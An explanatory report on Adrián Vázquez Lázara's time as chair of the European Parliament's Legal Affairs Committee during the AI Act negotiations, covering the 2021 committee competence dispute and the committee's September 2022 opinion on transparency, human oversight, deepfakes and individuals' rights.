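# Adrián Vázquez Lázara and the Legal Affairs Committee in the EU AI Act negotiations

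## How the Parliament assigns a bill, and why the Legal Affairs Committee wanted this one

Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of the European Parliament (MEP), chaired the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) from 17 February 2020 until June 2024, while the European Union negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act. When he became chair, he belonged to Ciudadanos, a Spanish liberal party whose MEPs sat in the Renew group. Since 2024 he has belonged to the conservative Partido Popular and the European People's Party (EPP) group. The European Parliament's *Adrián Vázquez Lázara* page lists him as vice-chair of the Committee on Constitutional Affairs and an ordinary member of JURI.

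The European Commission, which drafts nearly all EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) outlines how the proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, with heavier duties at higher levels. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Systems for listed high-risk uses had to meet mandatory requirements and pass a conformity assessment to show that they did. A third group had lighter duties, mainly transparency, and all other systems had no new obligations. Both the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, had to agree to the text before it could become law.

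The Parliament does most of its work on a bill in committee. The lead committee writes the report that the full Parliament votes on, and its members then negotiate with the Council. JURI sought a leading role on the AI Act but got the lesser role of associated committee, while the internal market committee (IMCO), which also handles consumer protection, and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) led together. How much JURI lost by this depends on the Parliament's procedural rules.

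### From the Commission's proposal to a committee

The May 2023 edition of Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2023) set out the following steps for assigning a bill.

1. The Parliament's President refers the proposal to the committee responsible, going by a list of committee remits in Annex VI of the rules. A President who is unsure which committee that is can first ask the Conference of Presidents, which consists of the President and the leaders of the political groups.
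2. If two or more committees claim the bill, they have four weeks from the announcement of the referral in plenary to take the question to the Conference of Committee Chairs. The chairs of all standing and special committees sit there.
3. The Conference of Committee Chairs recommends a solution. If it produces none, its own chair recommends one.
4. The Conference of Presidents decides. If it fails to do so within six weeks, the recommendation counts as approved.

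It is unclear when those six weeks began. Under the wording of Rule 211, they ran from when the committees submitted the question. According to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020), which its staff wrote for MEPs, they ran from the arrival of the recommendation. On the handbook's interpretation, the timetable had a gap, because the rule set no deadline for the committee chairs to make a recommendation. A later amendment, which did not apply in 2021, was apparently meant to address this. Its text, in the Parliament's legislative database, gives committees two weeks instead of four to raise a dispute and requires the chairs to issue a recommendation by their second meeting after that. In its note on the change, the Parliament gives avoiding delay as the purpose and adds "for the purpose of clarification" that the six weeks start with the recommendation.

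When a bill fell almost equally within the remits of several committees, or when different parts of it belonged to different committees, the Conference of Presidents could name one committee as lead and associate the others under Rule 57. When the subject fell "indissociably" within several remits and was also of major importance, it could make those committees joint leads under Rule 58. A committee that wanted to share the lead therefore had to argue that the bill couldn't sensibly be divided, while a committee content with protected responsibility for one part could argue that it could be.

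Associating committees was routine in the Parliament. European Parliament's *Associated committees (Rule 57)* (2021), an item in the plenary minutes of 7 October, lists LIBE as the lead committee on a report on the rule of law, with JURI and the budgetary control committee associated and three other committees giving ordinary opinions.

### What each committee could do

An opinion is a set of amendments that one committee sends to the lead committee. Any committee with a relevant remit could ask to give one, but the opinion's weight depended on the committee's status. The 2020 and 2023 editions of the handbook describe the same basic rights under the same rule numbers, so these rights applied both before and after the AI Act dispute.

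| | Ordinary opinion committee (Rule 56) | Associated committee (Rule 57) | Joint lead committees (Rule 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | The lead committee sets the deadline | The committees agree it together | The committees work to one timetable |
| Amendments in committee | The lead committee votes on them | The lead committee must accept those within an exclusive competence, and votes on the others | The committees vote together on a single draft report |
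| Amendments in plenary | It cannot table any | It can table them if the lead committee ignores its exclusive competence or rejects its amendments on shared matters | They can table them, acting jointly |
| Trilogues | No seat by right | No seat by right | They negotiate jointly |
| Conciliation | No seat by right | Its rapporteur has a seat | Their chairs and rapporteurs have seats |

The most valuable entry in the middle column is exclusive competence, which makes one parliamentary committee solely responsible for particular parts of a bill. Under Rule 57, the lead committee "shall accept without a vote" the associated committee's amendments to those parts. The associated committee in effect writes the committee text for them, even if every member of the lead committee dislikes the result. If the lead committee refused to accept the amendments, the associated committee could take them straight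 to the plenary.

This power covered only exclusive matters, and the rules left the chairs and rapporteurs concerned to negotiate which matters those were. If they disagreed, one of the committees could take the question back to the Conference of Presidents, which could decide which matters were exclusive or switch the whole bill to the joint procedure. The lead committee could still vote down the associated committee's amendments on shared matters, and the full Parliament could reject any amendment, including those on exclusive matters.

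Rule 74 set out who represented the Parliament in trilogues, the closed meetings in which negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law. The lead committee's rapporteur headed the Parliament's team, and the committee's chair, or a vice-chair picked by the chair, presided over it. The team also had to include the shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow a bill for the other political groups. The rule did not mention the rapporteur of an associated committee, but it did not exclude that person either, since it listed only who "at least" had to be on the team.

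JURI therefore had to negotiate for a place in trilogues. The code of conduct for negotiations in the European Parliament's handbook advised the chairs of associated committees to agree in advance on how they would cooperate during the talks. If they could not agree, the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs decided. Even an ordinary opinion committee could obtain a place through an informal arrangement known as "Rule 56+", so associated status strengthened JURI's bargaining position but did not entitle it to attend.

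Rule 57 guaranteed the associated rapporteur a seat only in conciliation, the formal last attempt at agreement after two failed readings. By the time of the AI Act, this guarantee mattered very little. According to the same handbook, there were no conciliations in the 2014 to 2019 term. Parliament and Council now reach nearly all their agreements in trilogues at first reading.

The Parliament has since abolished the associated procedure. Under the rules in force since 16 July 2024, described in Mańko's *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (2024), a committee either leads, alone or with up to two others, or gives an opinion. Opinion committees lost the right to have amendments accepted without a vote. In exchange, they can table their rejected amendments in plenary, and at first reading the lead committee must invite their rapporteurs, as advisers, to the meetings that prepare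 for negotiations. Committees and political groups now have two weeks to challenge a referral and must propose a reasoned alternative in writing. If more than three committees have an equal claim to a bill, the Parliament may set up a temporary committee as a last resort.

### JURI's claim to artificial intelligence

None of the committee remits in Annex VI, which the Parliament adopted in January 2014, mentions artificial intelligence. In 2021, each committee therefore had to interpret its existing remit as covering the subject.

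JURI's best support for a claim to lead on the AI Act was point 8 of its remit, which gave it "ethical questions related to new technologies". But point 8 also required JURI to handle such questions under the associated committee procedure, together with the other relevant committees. JURI was also responsible for EU acts that affect national civil, commercial, company, intellectual property and procedural law, which covers a fair amount of what can go wrong when a company sells or uses an AI system.

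The rival committees could cite wording in their remits that matched the proposal more closely. IMCO's remit included the harmonisation of technical standards, the digital single market and the protection of consumers' economic interests, and the proposal was much like other EU product legislation in requiring systems to pass a conformity assessment. LIBE's remit covered fundamental rights, data protection, most forms of discrimination and police cooperation. The industry committee also had a claim because its remit included information technology. Based on the text of Annex VI alone, JURI had a strong case for sharing the work but a weak one for leading it alone.

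What JURI had beyond the text was a record. In October 2020, half a year before the Commission's proposal, the Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI that JURI had prepared:

- one on an ethical framework for AI, with the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco as rapporteur;
- one on civil liability for harm that AI systems cause, with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss as rapporteur;
- one on intellectual property and AI, with the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné as rapporteur.

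The first two were formal requests to the Commission to propose legislation. The Parliament normally cannot introduce a bill itself, and such a request is the closest it can come. The Commission may decline, but it must give reasons. JURI's members could therefore argue that they should handle the AI bill because they had asked for one and had worked out in some detail what it might contain.

This is a reasonable political argument, but the Parliament's rules gave it little support. Rule 47 gave the committee behind such a request the task of monitoring how the Commission prepared the resulting proposal, but no right to lead once the proposal reached the Parliament. The Parliament assigned proposals according to the committee remits in Annex VI and did not treat earlier work on the subject as a criterion.

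The claim did hold on liability. JURI later led on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to get compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. JURI's members questioned Commissioner Henna Virkkunen at length about the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

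### What a committee chair can do

As JURI's chair, Vázquez Lázara sat on the Conference of Committee Chairs, which would make the recommendation in any dispute over which committee should handle the AI Act. The chairs of IMCO, LIBE and every other committee with an interest in the bill also sat on it. A chair can argue the committee's case and look for allies, but has no vote in the Conference of Presidents, where the group leaders decide.

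Rule 211 also allowed two or more chairs to agree among themselves which committee would take a bill, subject where necessary to authorisation for an associated procedure. If they reached no agreement and the Conference of Presidents chose association, Rule 57 made chairs and rapporteurs jointly responsible for identifying the exclusive and shared parts of the text. Securing a generous list of exclusive articles may well be the most consequential thing an associated committee's chair does on a bill.

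The assignment also affected the chair's own role. Under the rules, the chair of the lead committee presides over the Parliament's side in trilogues or chooses a vice-chair to do so, while the chair of an associated committee has no such role.

The chair runs the committee's business by calling meetings, proposing the agenda and the procedure for each bill, and ruling on whether amendments are admissible. The chair also leads meetings of the coordinators, one MEP from each political group, who usually decide which group will supply the rapporteur. That group then names the person. The rapporteur writes the first draft and seeks compromises with the shadow rapporteurs, and the committee's members vote on what goes into the final text. A chair can influence all this as any well-placed colleague can, but an opinion that JURI adopts is not evidence of what its chair thought or wanted. JURI's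 rapporteur for the AI Act was Voss, who had already written the committee's report on liability.

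## The 2021 dispute over which committees would lead

On 27 May 2021, before the Parliament had formally referred the AI Act to IMCO, the committee's coordinators decided that IMCO would write a report. They assigned it to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) for two points, which political groups use to obtain reports. The European Parliament's *Protokols* (2021), IMCO's minutes for that meeting, lists JURI, LIBE, the industry committee (ITRE) and the environment committee (ENVI) as committees for opinion. Under that plan, JURI would have had no articles of its own.

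### From the referral to the first joint meeting

The Parliament announced the referral to IMCO in plenary on 7 June, although IMCO's minutes give the date as 8 June. JURI and ITRE then each challenged IMCO's right to lead, LIBE asked to share the lead under Rule 58, and the culture committee (CULT) asked only for association under Rule 57. Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired IMCO, replied to all four in a letter to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs. She asked to keep the lead and offered the others cooperation under Rules 56 and 57, according to IMCO's minutes for 11 October (European Parliament, *Protokols*, 2021).

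The minutes record what the committees wanted but not their reasons. Under the rules, LIBE's request implied that the bill could not be divided, and the challenges from JURI and ITRE implied that the Parliament had chosen the wrong lead committee. A few days before the dispute ended, *Apéro* (2021), a column from the German news service Table.Media, attributed it to the "profile, power" and influence over the law that come with writing a report. The column added that the people with the most expertise often miss out.

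The chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs met online with the chairs of the committees concerned on 29 September, but they reached no agreement. On 8 October the Conference recommended a compromise that favoured JURI, under which JURI and IMCO would lead jointly and LIBE would be only an associated committee with shared competences. IMCO and JURI could then have voted down any LIBE amendment in committee. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported on 14 October that the proposal seemed to have revived the conflict.

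On 1 December the Conference of Presidents overrode the recommendation and made IMCO and LIBE joint leads. The table takes the claims and the outcome from IMCO's minutes for 25 January (European Parliament, *Pöytäkirja*, 2022), and the division of articles from *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024), an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Articles are numbered as in the Commission's proposal, with the final law's number in brackets where it differs.

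| Committee and rapporteur | Request | Recommendation, 8 October | Decision, 1 December | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO: Brando Benifei (S&D) | Keep the lead | Joint lead | Joint lead | Whole bill, with LIBE |
| LIBE: Dragoş Tudorache (Renew) | Joint lead | Associated, shared competences | Joint lead | Whole bill, with IMCO |
| JURI: Axel Voss (EPP) | Challenged IMCO's lead | Joint lead | "Rule 57+", exclusive and shared competences | Articles 13 (transparency to users), 14 (human oversight), 52 [50] (transparency of certain systems) and 69 [95] (codes of conduct) |
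| ITRE: Eva Maydell (EPP) | Challenged IMCO's lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | As recommended | Articles 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) and 55 [62] (measures for small firms and start-ups) |
| CULT: Marcel Kolaja (Greens) | Association | Associated, shared competences | As recommended | A say in Article 6 (classification of high-risk systems) |

Only the positions of JURI and LIBE changed between October and December. The Presidents roughly swapped them, but gave JURI exclusive competences that the October text had not offered LIBE.

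The Presidents usually followed the committee chairs' recommendations, but they had departed from one earlier that year. IMCO's May minutes cover five recommendations on other files, and the Presidents endorsed four of them. On the fifth, a regulation on batteries, the chairs had recommended that IMCO and ENVI lead jointly, but the Presidents acted on a proposal from the political groups and gave the lead to ENVI alone. JURI therefore had reason to treat its October success as provisional.

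The timing of the decision is harder to explain. A recommendation counted as approved after six weeks. Even if that period began only on 8 October, it ended on 19 November, 12 days before the Presidents decided. They may have extended the deadline, as the committee chairs did that autumn with one on the foreign subsidies bill, but IMCO's minutes contain no mention of an extension and no sign that JURI contested the decision for being late.

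The Parliament announced the new arrangement in plenary on 16 December. JURI's coordinators appointed Voss on 10 January 2022. IMCO and LIBE held their first joint meeting on the bill on 25 January, and Cavazzini and LIBE's chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, presided. Members questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department behind the proposal, for two and a half hours, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022).

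### What the delay cost

Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), published the day after the decision, put the dispute at seven months, counting from the Commission's proposal in April. The Parliament did not announce the referral until June, so the dispute itself delayed the bill by a little under six months. The Christmas break and the appointments that followed took up most of the next two months.

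Meanwhile, the Council worked on the text. On 3 December, two days after the Parliament had settled which committees would lead, telecommunications ministers were due to take stock of a partial compromise by the Slovenian presidency. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency’s work* reported that the compromise reworked the definitions and clarified that national security fell outside the law. The Parliament did not yet have its own draft.

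In March 2022, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) described seven parliamentary committees working at great speed to catch up after almost a year without substantive work. In July, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) predicted that the tight timetable would make compromise harder.

The lost months probably mattered less than these reports suggest. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, a year and a half after the Presidents' decision, so its members spent about three times as long negotiating the content as deciding who would lead. A special committee on AI, which Tudorache chaired, also kept working during the dispute and finished its report in March 2022, in time for the lead committees to draw on it.

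### What JURI won and lost

JURI had four of the bill's 85 articles, but two of them contained some of the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 required providers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Article 14 required a design that lets people oversee a system and, where necessary, stop it. Article 52 covered telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, and Article 69 encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk category. JURI may have got these articles because they fit its remit for the ethics of new technologies fairly well.

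Exclusive competence over them was a gain, because in April 2021 the Presidents had given JURI, LIBE and ITRE only shared competences as associated committees in IMCO's work on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

But JURI had no exclusive competence over the parts of the bill that caused the most political argument: the definition of AI, the list of banned practices, the list of high-risk uses and the fines. JURI did well compared with the May 2021 plan, which gave it only an ordinary opinion, but it lost much of what the October recommendation had offered, including a joint vote on the whole report and a guaranteed place in the trilogues.

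*Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, reported that Voss was "somewhat unhappy" and would have preferred JURI to lead. It said the committee was left with only individual articles.

It is unclear what the plus in "Rule 57+" added, since the rules contained no such category. The label resembles "Rule 56+", the informal arrangement for ordinary opinion committees. In one example of that arrangement from IMCO's January minutes, the opinion committees' rapporteurs on an industrial strategy report were to be invited to ITRE's hearings and its meetings of shadow rapporteurs. The plus probably gave Voss similar access on the AI Act. However, Taylor Wessing's overview says that ITRE had an extended role in the negotiations and does not say the same of JURI, although IMCO's minutes give the plus only to JURI.

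### Vázquez Lázara's part in the dispute

When Vázquez Lázara became JURI chair, Iberian Lawyer's *EU Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs elects Adrián Vázquez as new chair* noted that the chair represents the committee inside and outside the Parliament. Arguing for JURI's claim was therefore part of his job. There is very little evidence of how he did it, and no public statement by him on the dispute has been found.

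IMCO's minutes attribute the challenge to JURI as a committee. They mention Cavazzini's letter in reply but no letter from Vázquez Lázara. Committees usually made such claims by letter that year, often in their chair's name, so he may well have signed one. He probably also took part in the online meeting of 29 September, since his committee had challenged the lead. The minutes refer only to the "relevant Committee Chairs" and do not name them or record what they argued.

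JURI's minutes from the period add little. The European Parliament's *Proces-verbal* (2021) for 27 May, the day IMCO assigned its report, has no item on the AI Act and no announcements from the chair. Vázquez Lázara spoke at that meeting about the Digital Services Act and stood in for his Renew colleague Stéphane Séjourné in the debate on the related Digital Markets Act. On 13 July, just after the four-week period for claiming the AI Act ended, he announced the coordinators' latest decisions. The European Parliament's *Proces-verbal* (2021) for that day lists several appointments, including his own as rapporteur on children's rights in civil, administrative and family proceedings, but nothing on the AI Act.

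He next appears in connection with the bill after the dispute was over. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022) shows that JURI re-elected him as chair by acclamation on 26 January 2022, and that he then announced the coordinators' appointment of Voss. JURI held its first debate on the AI Act that afternoon. Voss, three members from other groups and two Commission officials spoke. The minutes do not list Vázquez Lázara as a speaker, but this is weak evidence of his level of interest in the bill, since a chair running a debate often leaves the argument to others.

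Vázquez Lázara's committee lost the joint lead, but his political group at the time, Renew, gained one of the two lead rapporteurs, Tudorache. The public record does not show whether he fought the swap or accepted it quietly.

### Whether the settlement became a precedent

By October 2022 the AI Act had become a standard example of what was wrong with the Parliament's rules for settling committee disputes. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with the months between the Commission's proposal and the decision of 1 December 2021, and described plans to prevent a repeat. The reform debate led to the option of a temporary committee. Agence Europe's *MEPs suggest setting up temporary committees to settle internal conflicts of competence* reported that the constitutional affairs committee backed the option in March 2024, and the Parliament included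 it in its rules that July.

Four committees (IMCO, LIBE, JURI and ITRE) wanted to lead or share the lead in 2021, so the dispute might have met the condition that more than three committees claim a bill. But the adopted rule also requires the committees' claims to be equal, and neither the October recommendation nor the December decision treated them as equal. A temporary committee would also have taken the bill away from every committee that wanted it, which gives the chairs a reason to settle before one is set up.

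The new rules were tested in late 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments*, reported on 4 December that two committees had challenged the plans for handling the package. The Parliament resolved the dispute within two weeks and kept IMCO and LIBE as joint leads, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*. JURI gave an opinion in February 2026, which the European Parliament's page on Vázquez Lázara lists among his recent activities.

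The 2021 settlement has held for the AI Act itself. This is limited evidence of a precedent, because a parliament has a practical reason to send amendments to the committees that wrote the original law. The later dispute may have been shorter partly because of the new two-week limit on challenges and partly because the main argument had already taken place in 2021.

Committees other than IMCO and LIBE still led on some technology bills after the settlement. In June 2022 the Conference of Presidents confirmed ITRE as the lead on the Chips Act, a law to support semiconductor production, after a disagreement with JURI and IMCO (Agence Europe, *Chips Act’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms Industry and Research Committee*). JURI still led on AI where the subject was civil law, as with the AI Liability Directive. It also shared the lead with IMCO on the revised rules for defective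 products, the arrangement that the committee chairs had recommended for the AI Act in October 2021. When the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, IMCO's members voted to keep working on the subject, while JURI had not yet decided what to do (Kroet 2025).

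## The Legal Affairs Committee's opinion of September 2022

On 5 September 2022 JURI adopted its opinion on the AI Act by 17 votes to 1. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contains 154 amendments to the Commission's proposal. Some reduced the duties of companies that build or use AI systems, and others gave individuals rights that the Commission had not proposed. Only 32 of the amendments concerned the four articles over which JURI had exclusive competence, and IMCO and LIBE were free to reject the rest.

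### From Voss's draft to the vote

After his appointment as rapporteur, Voss opened a consultation on the bill, according to de la Prida on the legal news site JD Supra. His draft opinion is dated 2 March (European Parliament, *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, 2022). JURI discussed the bill on 26 January, 15 March and 28 March. The other members' amendments start at number 310 (European Parliament, *Amendments 310*, 2022), so Voss's draft probably contained 309 amendments.

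Voss set out his priorities at the meeting on 28 March, which Agence Europe covered in *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. He wanted a definition of AI that excluded "traditional systems" and a high-risk category with few systems. He also wanted to avoid duplicating duties in the Digital Services Act, the proposed Data Act and cybersecurity law. He argued that nobody can build an unbiased system without good data, and he questioned how the bill would fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision, as one answer. The Commission planned to propose liability rules later that year. Voss called this "too late" and thought it made little sense to settle the requirements for AI before liability. The Parliament also had to choose between creating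 a new agency and strengthening existing bodies to oversee the law.

By then, members had submitted about 600 amendments. Pascal Durand, speaking for his Renew colleague Karen Melchior, objected that the report would open up citizens' data without their consent. Voss's interview with Mangin of Agence Europe also focused on definitions, clarifications and the GDPR.

Much of this agenda is missing from the adopted text. JURI did not amend the Commission's definition of AI, its list of high-risk uses or its article on training data. These lay outside JURI's exclusive competence, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because JURI amended many other provisions that did too. The political groups may have failed to agree on them. Voss had more success on governance and on overlaps with other laws.

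JURI had planned to vote on 13 July, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Josianne Cutajar's report for opinion adopted by European Parliament* (2022). The industry and culture committees had adopted their opinions in mid-June, and the transport committee voted on 12 July. It is unclear why JURI waited until September.

Vázquez Lázara voted in favour, as did the three other Renew members who took part, including Durand and Melchior. So did all the participating members from the EPP, S&D, the Greens and the far-right Identity and Democracy group, along with one unattached member. Cornelia Ernst of The Left cast the only vote against. Because the majority was so broad, Vázquez Lázara's vote is weak evidence of what he thought of any particular amendment.

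There is no sign that he tabled amendments himself. The first 13 in the March volume, which concern the bill's opening recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), came from five political groups other than his own, Renew. But 13 is a small share of some 600, and he may have tabled amendments to other provisions.

### JURI's own articles

In the bill, a "user" was an organisation or professional that operates an AI system, such as a bank or a hospital, and a "provider" was whoever develops the system and puts it on the market. JURI added a definition of a third party, the "affected person", who is subject to the system or affected by it.

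| Provision | Commission's proposal | JURI's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1), transparency | Users can "interpret the system's output" | Providers and users can "reasonably understand the system's functioning", and users can explain its decisions to affected persons |
| Article 13(2), instructions | Information is concise, complete, correct and clear | Information is concise, correct, clear and "to the extent possible complete" |
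| Article 14(1), human oversight | People can oversee the system effectively | Oversight is "proportionate to the risks", and the overseers have AI literacy, support and authority |
| Article 14(4)(a), understanding | Overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | Overseers "sufficiently understand" the relevant ones |
| Article 14(4)(e), stopping | Overseers can intervene or use a stop button | The system halts in a safe state, with an exception where interference would raise the risks or harm performance |
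| Article 52(3), deep fakes | Users label realistic fake images, audio or video of people, objects, places or events | Users label fake text, audio or visuals of people saying or doing things they did not, without their consent |
| Article 69, codes of conduct | Voluntary codes extend the high-risk requirements to other systems | Codes can also show that a system respects a set of general principles |

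JURI's change to Article 13 would have required providers to use "all technical means available", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make a high-risk system's output interpretable when the system went on the market. The instructions would also have had to state how far the system could explain its own decisions. This was more specific and arguably stricter than the Commission's text, which required only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". JURI also acknowledged in a new recital that some systems cannot explain a decision beyond the initial input data, and said that in such cases they should clearly state that no explanation is available.

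Other edits to the article favoured providers. The Commission's text required them to warn of "known or foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the opinion added "clearly" before "known". A provider could have used that word to defend leaving out a risk that was known but disputed.

Replacing "fully" with "sufficiently" in the human oversight requirements was a sensible correction. Hardly anyone fully understands a large machine-learning model, including the people who built it, so a hospital or an employer could not have met the Commission's standard. The exception to the stop button is harder to defend. A sudden stop can be dangerous, for instance when a system is steering a vehicle or controlling a patient's treatment. But JURI also exempted cases where interference "would negatively impact the performance" of the system, which stopping it nearly always does. The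 reference to the state of the art might have narrowed the exception, but the text did not specify how.

JURI's definition of a deep fake included text, which the Commission's did not, but it covered only depictions of people. A fabricated video of an explosion with nobody in it would have needed a label under the Commission's wording but probably not under JURI's. The label had to be clearly visible and, whenever possible, name whoever had made the content. For satire, films, video games and similar works, a disclosure that did not hamper the display of the work was enough.

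JURI made two further changes to Article 52. People dealing with a chatbot would have been told, where relevant, which functions used AI, who was responsible for decisions and how to object. Organisations using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation would have needed people's consent before processing their data, with an exception for biometric categorisation in law enforcement.

JURI kept the codes of conduct voluntary but listed what they should cover, including effects on vulnerable people, existing biases, democratic processes and the environment. A provider that adopted a code would have to put at least one person in charge of monitoring it internally.

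### Changes to the rest of the bill

**General principles.** A new Article 4a set out six principles for all AI systems:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- social and environmental well-being.

They came from an expert group that had advised the Commission. The article began by stating that all operators "shall respect" them, but its second paragraph removed most of the force of that obligation. Providers and users of high-risk systems would comply by meeting the bill's existing requirements, and for all other systems JURI only "strongly encouraged" voluntary application.

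This was less than the Socialists and Democrats had asked for. Their members in JURI wanted binding "ethical principles" and mandatory codes of conduct for every AI system, according to *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work.

Article 4b required providers and users to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems. They had to consider the employees' training and the people on whom the system would be used. "Sufficient" meant enough to help the organisation comply with the Act. The EU and its member states also had to promote AI literacy more widely. Much of the accompanying recital follows wording the Socialists and Democrats had proposed.

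The Commission had placed most duties on the provider, but AI systems often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Under JURI's Article 23a, a company became the new provider of a high-risk system if it put its own name on the system, modified it substantially or changed its intended purpose. The same applied to a company that sold an open source system or adapted a general purpose one to a specific use. In most of these cases the original company stopped being the provider, but still had to give the new provider the information it needed to comply.

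General purpose AI systems, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, were an exception. Their original developers kept a substantial share of the duties even after another company had adapted the system. If the system could serve as a high-risk one, they had to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy, and parts of those on transparency and oversight. They also had to assess foreseeable misuse and take measures against it. JURI adopted the opinion almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

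The last paragraph of the same article may have undercut these duties. It exempted third parties that supply software, including "general purpose application programming interfaces", from being providers. Many developers sell access to their models through such interfaces, so they could have argued that they were exempt.

**Exemptions.** JURI took three kinds of system or activity wholly or partly out of the law:

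- research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, if it respects fundamental rights and EU law;
- open source systems, until someone puts them into service or charges for them, including by selling technical support;
- systems used strictly between businesses, which would escape the high-risk rules if they posed no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights.

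The bill classified systems as high-risk by their use, without testing each one for harm, so some harmless systems would have been included. JURI's business-to-business exemption did not specify who would decide that a system was harmless. Presumably the company would have made the first assessment itself.

The Commission's proposal excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. JURI deleted the paragraph containing this exclusion without giving a reason. It did not amend recital 12, which still described military systems as excluded where their use fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy. A recital cannot create an exemption on its own, so the deletion would have left the scope of the law in doubt. It is unclear whether JURI meant to regulate weapons or to leave the matter to the lead committees.

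Articles 56 to 58, on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, received 37 amendments, more than JURI's four exclusive articles combined. The Commission had planned to chair the Board itself, as an advisory body of national authorities. JURI made it an independent body with its own legal personality and secretariat, to be chaired jointly by the Commission and a representative of the member states.

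JURI also proposed giving the Board power over national regulators. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where the provider or user had its central administration would lead, much as under the GDPR. If the authorities seriously disagreed, the Board would have three months to issue a binding decision. The Commission would later assess whether an EU agency would do the job better.

The opinion would have required providers to report serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, instead of the 15 days the Commission had proposed. Providers would not have had to report an incident again if another EU law already required a report.

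Four new articles dealt with individuals' rights and remedies. Under Article 69a, anyone who believed that a provider or user had breached their rights under the Act could complain to a supervisory authority. Article 69b let people go to court over the authority's decision or failure to act. Article 69c created a right to an explanation of decisions based on an AI system's output. Article 69d brought the Act under the EU directive on representative actions, which lets organisations such as consumer groups sue on behalf of many people.

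### A refused loan

Suppose a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, and the bank refuses a customer a loan because of a low score. The firm is the provider, the bank is the user and the customer is the affected person. The Commission's proposal treated credit scoring as high-risk, with an exemption for small providers that build a system for their own use. The business-to-business exemption would not have helped the firm or the bank, because being refused a loan can affect the customer's fundamental rights.

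Under Article 13, the firm would have had to use the best available techniques to make the scores interpretable before selling the system. It would also have had to give the bank instructions, in the country's language, covering the system's accuracy, its clearly known risks (such as discrimination against some applicants) and how far the system could explain a score. The bank's staff had to learn enough from the instructions to explain a decision to a customer.

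Article 14 required the firm to design the system so that the bank's staff could monitor it, notice anomalies and stop it if necessary. JURI also kept the Commission's requirement that overseers be able to disregard or override a result. The bank had to assign oversight to employees with the necessary AI literacy and authority. These rules did not require a person to review every refusal, so the bank could still have refused the customer a loan without anyone there looking at the application.

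Under Article 69c, the customer would have received an explanation with the refusal. It had to cover the AI system's role in the decision, the main parameters and the input data. The bank might have written that the decision rested mostly on the score, which two missed payments had lowered. JURI's text referred to an explanation from "the provider or the user" without specifying which, but the bank was the obvious candidate because it made and communicated the decision. The customer could have given up the right by explicit consent and later withdrawn that consent.

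If the customer suspected a breach, they could complain under Article 69a to the authority where they lived or worked, or where the breach took place. The authority had three months to give a preliminary response and six months to decide. After that, the customer could take the authority to court.

The customer would not necessarily have got the loan or any money. The complaint concerned compliance with the Act, and the court case under Article 69b was against the authority, not the bank. The article mentioned compensation, repair and price reduction, but these consumer-law remedies make little sense in a dispute with a regulator. Compensation from the firm or the bank would have depended mainly on liability law, which Voss had wanted to settle at the same time.

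Articles 69a and 69c applied to every AI system covered by the Act, while Article 13 applied only to high-risk ones. A customer scored by a small lender's own exempt system would therefore have had the same right to an explanation, but the lender would have had no duty to build a system that could provide one.

### Lighter duties and new rights

The press and industry focused more on the relief for companies than on the rights. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) reported the exceptions for research and business-to-business systems, the clearer division of responsibilities and the AI Board, but did not mention complaints or explanations.

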